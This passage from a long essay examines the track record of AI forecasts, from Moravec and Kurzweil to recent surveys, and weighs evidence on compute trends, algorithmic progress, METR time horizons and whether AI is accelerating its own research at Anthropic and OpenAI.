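| Moravec | 1998 | a $1,000 computer matches the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2020s | close |
| Moravec | 1998 | machines match people even at movement and social life | about 2050 | open |
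| Yudkowsky's institute | 2001 | an AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | failed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | people multiply their intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | open |

Every forecast date for general machine intelligence that has passed was wrong, while Moravec's dates for hardware have held up well. By Kurzweil's 2024 figures, $1,000 already buys more computing power than Moravec forecast for that price. By a stricter count of only full-precision arithmetic, a $1,000 graphics card from 2025 reached a little over half of Moravec's figure. The forecasters who were wrong usually underestimated how long it would take to work out how to use the hardware.

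Two of the missed forecasts came true 25 to 30 years late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Such cases support the defenders' claim that some forecasters were early rather than mistaken, at least when the forecaster named a test that a machine could pass. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is harder to meet than Turing's. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that let each judge question each candidate for two hours.

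The period Vinge predicted doesn't end until 2030, though Musk and Altman would presumably say that events have already proved him right. A list like this also favours the boldest forecasts, because people remember them best. A fairer test needs a larger collection of forecasts.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had compiled from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median member's estimate for a group of experts, and the year given for a 50% chance. He left dates for a partial AI or a superintelligence unchanged. These choices can matter a great deal. Treating "within a hundred years" as a range gives a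 date fifty years earlier than "in about a hundred years", although the two speakers probably meant much the same.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Like the companies O'Sullivan describes, researchers may favour such a date because it is unlikely to embarrass them during their careers.

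Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but the research group AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017). This counts against the idea that fear of death determines the date, although that fear might still attract people to the subject.

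The study became best known for its claim that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That result came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field:

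| Group | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so a few predictions could change these percentages a lot. Still, the cluster remains after the correction, and it is strongest among people who work on AGI. They may know more than others, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose that work.

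AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that did not concern general AI, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because someone who expects nothing soon has less reason to announce it. In the cleaned collection, the median year by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2037, so most of the predicted dates have not yet passed and those forecasts cannot be counted as failures.

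### Grading Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for others to grade his predictions. He graded those for 2009 first himself, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), where he counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

To get an outside opinion for *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers on the website Youtopia did the same separately. A later project repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, and Slashdot published the percentages.

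| Graded by | Year forecast | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining statements were partly correct in Kurzweil's grading, and undecided in the others.

Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads a prediction. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as computers, while some volunteers would have pictured a laptop. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint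 about his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear", which he could defend by pointing to the tiny processors inside other products.

Kurzweil marked forecasts as essentially correct if he expected them to come true within a few years, because his book had made predictions by decade, while the volunteers judged whether they had come true by the named year. The volunteers may also have been unaware of products that existed but were not yet widespread, and Kurzweil, who follows new technology closely, may have thought such products more common than they were.

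How a grader divides the text into statements can also change the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would change little. Dividing the text can also lower the score, because one wrong assumption about virtual reality can make several statements false. The assessors unanimously rejected five statements for 2019, all about lifelike virtual presence or touch.

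*more on technological forecasting accuracy*, by the futurist Andy Hines, calls Kurzweil's self-assessment "essentially sound". Hines gave his own forecasts from the 1990s similar marks, but because he too was grading himself, his agreement is weak evidence. The outside gradings are more credible, and they show that Kurzweil's record is respectable for such specific claims but that he overrates it. Armstrong thinks even 30% is far better than chance. That is probably true, but nobody knows how many of these predictions an informed reader in 1999 would have got right.

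Kurzweil's score also fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. This gives some reason to distrust his details for 2029, but less to distrust the computing trend, since most of the failures concerned devices and how people would use them. One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed in 2020 that he had done better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation had become good only in the previous few years, just in time for 2019.

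### Booms and winters

Critics often place the missed dates in a longer history, in which big promises repeatedly attract money to AI and a "winter" follows when the results disappoint. The usual account has two winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second starting in the late 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

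Accounts of that winter usually begin with the mathematician James Lighthill, whose 1973 report attacked British work on AI. Funding did tighten for some prominent laboratories, and the US Congress restricted military funding to work with a direct military use. But Haigh looked beyond those laboratories and found that membership of SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent organization. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the decade. These figures measure interest in AI rather than research results, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse of the field.

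Haigh accepts the second AI winter and thinks it lasted longer than people usually say. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, traces it to expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought them to save on experts, then found they had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 the computer maker DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own expert systems. Interest fell for two decades, and by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

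At a conference in 1984, during the AI boom, a worried AI researcher named Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years ahead. Military vehicles would fail to drive themselves, Japan's national computing project would come to nothing, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He called this unlikely, but Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as he had described. It is one of the most accurate dated scenarios in the history of AI.

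Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade was still wrong, and Haigh agrees that the methods of the time failed conspicuously to deliver. He adds that equally optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases eventually came true, so optimism alone did not distinguish the bad forecasts. Haigh's revision does weaken the argument that every AI boom must end in a bust, because it leaves one clear example instead of the two that critics had counted.

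### What decades of failure prove

AI researchers have been trying to build a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI) since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to work out how much their long failure should lower our estimate of the chance that they will soon succeed. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived.

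Laplace's rule, which the previous section applied to false announcements, gives a simple answer. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects this because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which would have been absurd in 1956. He prefers a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the starting chance is 1/X, then in his preferred version the chance after n failed years is

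1/(X + n).

We can use this to calculate how much the failures matter. The middle column below gives the chance of success in the first 16 years, as someone would have estimated it in 1956. The last column gives the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures.

| Chance in the first year | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | 16 years to 2036, seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 20% |
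| 1 in 100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Decades of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the confidence of someone who expected quick success, as Simon did, but should hardly change the view of someone who thought from the start that the work would take centuries. Davidson concludes that anyone who now puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on that initial pessimism, because the failures alone don't justify so low an estimate.

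Years are also a crude measure of effort. If each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in total research or in the computing power used for AI, a period of rapid growth contains many more trials. Under Davidson's central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computing power. He then combined the three measures and gave a 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

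Davidson chose the weights by intuition and says others would get different results. He deliberately left out all evidence of what AI systems can do. The 8% is therefore a starting point that a forecaster should adjust for that evidence, and there is far more of it now than in 2021. The calculation is most useful as a reply to people who think seventy years of failure settles the matter.

### Does the date always recede?

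Critics, including O'Sullivan, often complain that human-level AI stays the same number of years away however long people wait. The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* sceptically in 2005, and when he reposted the review in *Singularity review repost* (2012), he saw little need to change it.

The old predictions partly support the complaint. AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits, although most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The two groups were different people, so the finding doesn't show that individuals postponed their dates. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 since 1999, so his wait has shrunk from thirty years to three.

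Repeated surveys provide a better test because the question stays the same. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The online platform Metaculus publishes a running forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive.

| Forecast | Asked in | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
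| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | about 2031 | 6 or 7 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' date moved 14 years earlier, with nearly all of the change in the last year, after the release of ChatGPT. This refutes the claim that the date always recedes, but it does not make the new date reliable. In the same 2023 survey, the median answer for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the wording of the question changed the answer by almost seventy years.

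On Metaculus, the forecast date for general AI recently moved later by a year or more in the nineteen months between the two readings. Forecasters still expected it in about six years, which fits the complaint. In 2020, however, they had thought it was decades away, so over the longer period their date moved much closer.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, because the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The experts' date is 24 years away, as was the date researchers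 gave in 2023, and there is reason for some suspicion because both fall within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular.

Shorter-range forecasts can be proved wrong sooner. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the events it described were on schedule. At that pace, events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around May 2029, about a year and a half late. That error would be real but small compared with Simon's. The May 2029 date assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

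### When sceptics give dates

Sceptics run less risk of being proved wrong because they seldom give a date by which something will still be impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions to cool what he saw as irrational excitement about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and promised to grade the predictions every year for 32 years. He has done so each year since 2019, including in *predictions scorecard 2020 january 01* (2020).

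Other forecasts have done badly. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go, but it took them nineteen. In 2014 the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio said that describing the contents of a picture would be one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do. Google released a program that did it one month later, according to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*.

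Two anecdotes can mislead as easily as Simon's failures, but the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts systematically. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster said 2.3% and the median expert 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The institute now says that the experts it consulted in 2026 are probably underestimating progress as well.

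## Have the trends held, and do the gains compound?

Judging the trend argument requires knowing which trends have continued and whether the argument relied on them, because a forecast can come true for reasons its author did not give. The test for the self-improvement argument is how much AI already speeds up AI research and whether each gain makes the next one easier to achieve.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

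Kurzweil's dates depend on how much computing $1,000 buys. In his 2005 formula, that amount more than doubles every year by the 2020s. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' speed per dollar has risen by about 30% a year, when chips are compared on the same type of arithmetic. For 2024, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000. Kurzweil's own figure for that year, half a trillion calculations for a dollar, is about 46 times lower. Computing kept getting cheaper, but without the extra acceleration in his formula.

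Transistors have also shrunk more slowly. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and the B200 of 2024 has 208 billion. That increase outpaces Moore's law only because the B200 joins two large chips in one package. Each has about 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100 on a similar area of silicon. Designers made up some of the difference with less precise arithmetic. Neural networks still work well when each number is stored in 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32, and a chip can do several low-precision calculations in the time of one precise one. Kurzweil expected new methods to take over when transistors could no longer shrink, and this partly supports his prediction, although 4-bit numbers leave little room for further cuts in precision.

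The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen. All three estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports the one for the total stock of chips.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, same arithmetic | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
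| Computing used to train the largest models, 2010 to 2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |

Cheaper chips explain only about a sixth of the growth in the last row, counted in doublings. The rest came from lower-precision arithmetic, longer training runs and, above all, buying more chips. Companies were willing to pay for them because of scaling laws, which let them predict how much a model would improve if they trained it with more computing power. Kurzweil included growing budgets in his equations, but he took his dates from the price of computing. Investors can stop the growth in chip purchases, the trend that did most to produce today's AI.

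### Hardware and the brain

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, which Kurzweil now shares, and a tenth of the one he used in 2005. The chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so companies could rent out brain-scale hardware by the hour before individuals could afford to buy it.

At 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a brain does about 10²³ in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly 200 times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

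| Estimate of the brain, calculations a second | Thirty years of thinking | GPT-4's training, in such lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10²³ | about 200 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10²⁵ | about 2 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, simulating every neuron) | 10²⁸ | about 1/500 |

GPT-4 could state far more facts than any person but could not do most people's jobs. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, engineers were using computing power far less efficiently than the brain does, and McCarthy was right that AI needed better ideas as well as faster machines. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, computers had only just become powerful enough. Either way, Moravec's broader claim that a shortage of computing power had held AI back has held up well, because the methods that now work use enormous amounts of it.

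### Progress in algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects wider estimates, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Because these rates compound, the gap between the low and high estimates grows quickly over time.

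| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| All stages of training, low estimate | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
| All stages of training, high estimate | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of the recent progress happened in those later stages, so an estimate that covers only pretraining will be lower. Estimates are also difficult because some new methods save a lot of computing in large models but hardly any in small ones. AI companies have also stopped publishing how much computing they use, so every estimate for models since 2024 is uncertain.

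If the largest savings appear only in large models, some of what people call algorithmic progress came from buying more chips. That fits the trend argument's premise that software improves as faster hardware becomes affordable. Kurzweil planned to get the software by copying the brain, but researchers got it mostly by training networks on text and then, by trial and error, on problems with checkable answers.

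### Rising scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. According to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch, an outside group, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has shown a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

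A point on the index has no obvious meaning, so it helps to compare the index with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. On METR's type of curve, its odds of success double each time the task length halves, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on short tasks.

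In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to what METR measured directly.

METR has struggled to build tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports results from a suite with much longer tasks. According to The Information's report on those results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months and GPT-6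 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

Kinniment and her colleagues also tested models on work that a program cannot mark. They asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this weakness to how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to use for teaching a model to choose a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to confirm.

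Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the standard version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Even the lower score is a large rise since the test came out in March, when no leading model had reached 1%. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* suggests that such jumps happen because laboratories concentrate on a new test once they see that it is within reach of their current methods. The score then climbs steeply without an equal rise in general intelligence.

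### Do research returns fall too fast?

The loop produces runaway growth if machines do all the research and r is above 1. Here r measures how strongly an increase in total research raises the level of a technology.

The best-known evidence that returns fall is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and colleagues. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

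For chips, the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the number of researchers, estimated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. Research productivity therefore fell eighteenfold, which is the figure Thorstad cites. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, but growth did not accelerate out of control because people did the research.

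Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers. An explosion, or any acceleration that sustains itself without more staff or chips, requires

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The first number, r, is the return to research. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In the simple model of a machine that does all its own research, the last two numbers are both 1, so only r matters. For chips, the second number was close to zero.

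One way to estimate r for AI is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, so one can assume that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
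| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The published estimates of algorithmic progress thus fall on both sides of the threshold. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth consider what would happen once AI could do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If progress still sped up, a shortage of hardware would not prevent an explosion. In a follow-up model in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That makes an explosion slightly more likely than not once AI does all the software research, but the range is so wide that better data could easily reverse the conclusion.

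Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Over a year in which the index rises 14 points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 3.3 at 9% a point, compared with about 7 at 15%. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

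They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest input is engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. If engineers overestimate their gains, the loop would look stronger than it is. The tools have improved a great deal since then, though, so today's programmers may not be wrong by as much.

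The loop could also start and then stall if AI is very good at improving one part of the training process and the other parts soon account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Experiments might be another bottleneck, because AI still has to wait for their results. By one estimate, experiments and other preliminary runs used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one study that tried to measure how well additional researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and it was inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the evidence for each bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

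A real acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep improving at optimizing code, which the loop depends on, without improving as quickly at medicine, law or management. People outside the laboratories might then see little economic effect.

### What the laboratories report

Most evidence about AI doing AI research comes from two companies that sell AI.

| Measure | Latest result | Who measured it |
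|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | over 80%, up from under 5% | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff attribute to its best internal model | about 12-fold | the staff themselves, in polls and interviews |
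| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March | OpenAI |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | about twice the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The first four rows describe activity, and a company can write far more code without making better models any sooner. In an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures. "Leads" also suggests more independence than there is, because people still supervise the work.

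The last row covers the only attempt by outsiders to measure the result. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's statistical estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%.

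Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version of that report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters mainly because anyone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own data suggested.

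There are good reasons to treat METR's result with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They could be right even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

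Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it requires the public to trust a company that benefits from both the secrecy and the publicity.

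The staff's 12-fold gain and METR's twofold gain can both be right. If a little over half of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest goes at the same speed as before, the work as a whole goes only twice as fast. But METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions, so the 12-fold figure deserves more caution.

### Benchmarks against real work

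Naam mainly argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. From data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist in the right field may be up to ten times faster.

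He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. This is correct as far as it goes, but the choice of 80% matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, contains success rates for two lengths of task. If one takes the middle of each range and assumes the same type of curve as METR's, the rates imply roughly these horizons:

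| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at a minority of short ones. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and the forecasters are describing different parts of the same curve.

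Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents complete 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Most of the ideas still come from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. This model is the first public release that OpenAI rates "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

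In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote that under some tentative extrapolations AI would automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. Some of these researchers work for companies that build AI, but others, like Bengio, do not, which makes the paper harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. The mid-2028 date depends heavily on which horizon one extends. Starting from a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches three months of work around the end of 2027. Starting from 2¼ hours and doubling every five months, it reaches that length at the beginning of 2030. Neither extrapolation measures whether AI would choose projects worth doing.

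### What each side must concede

Capability rose faster than most sceptics and many people in the field expected. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. He adds that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. LeCun answers that intelligence is what one uses on problems one has never trained for. That is a fair test, but ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt at it, and scores there rose too.

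Nobody has shown a runaway loop. The one calibrated estimate puts the feedback below the level such a loop would need, and the strongest outside evidence of acceleration comes from a single company and is mostly secret. A doubling of pace would be a large change, but it could happen once without compounding. To show that the gains compound, a laboratory would have to keep its staff and computing power fixed and still speed up from one model to the next, but so far every leading laboratory has been adding to both.

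## Does the forecast bring itself about?

Laboratories keep adding staff and computing power partly because they expect the investment to lead to machines more capable than people. If this expectation does contribute to the growth, the forecast is one cause of the trend that people cite as evidence for it.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used a story about a bank to explain how a belief can bring about what it predicts. On a Wednesday morning in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The belief was false when people first acted on it, and their actions made it true. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failed bank as proof that they were right. Merton contrasted this with Halley's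 comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. He also noted that a forecast can defeat itself. If a radio station warns of a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road, the jam never forms.

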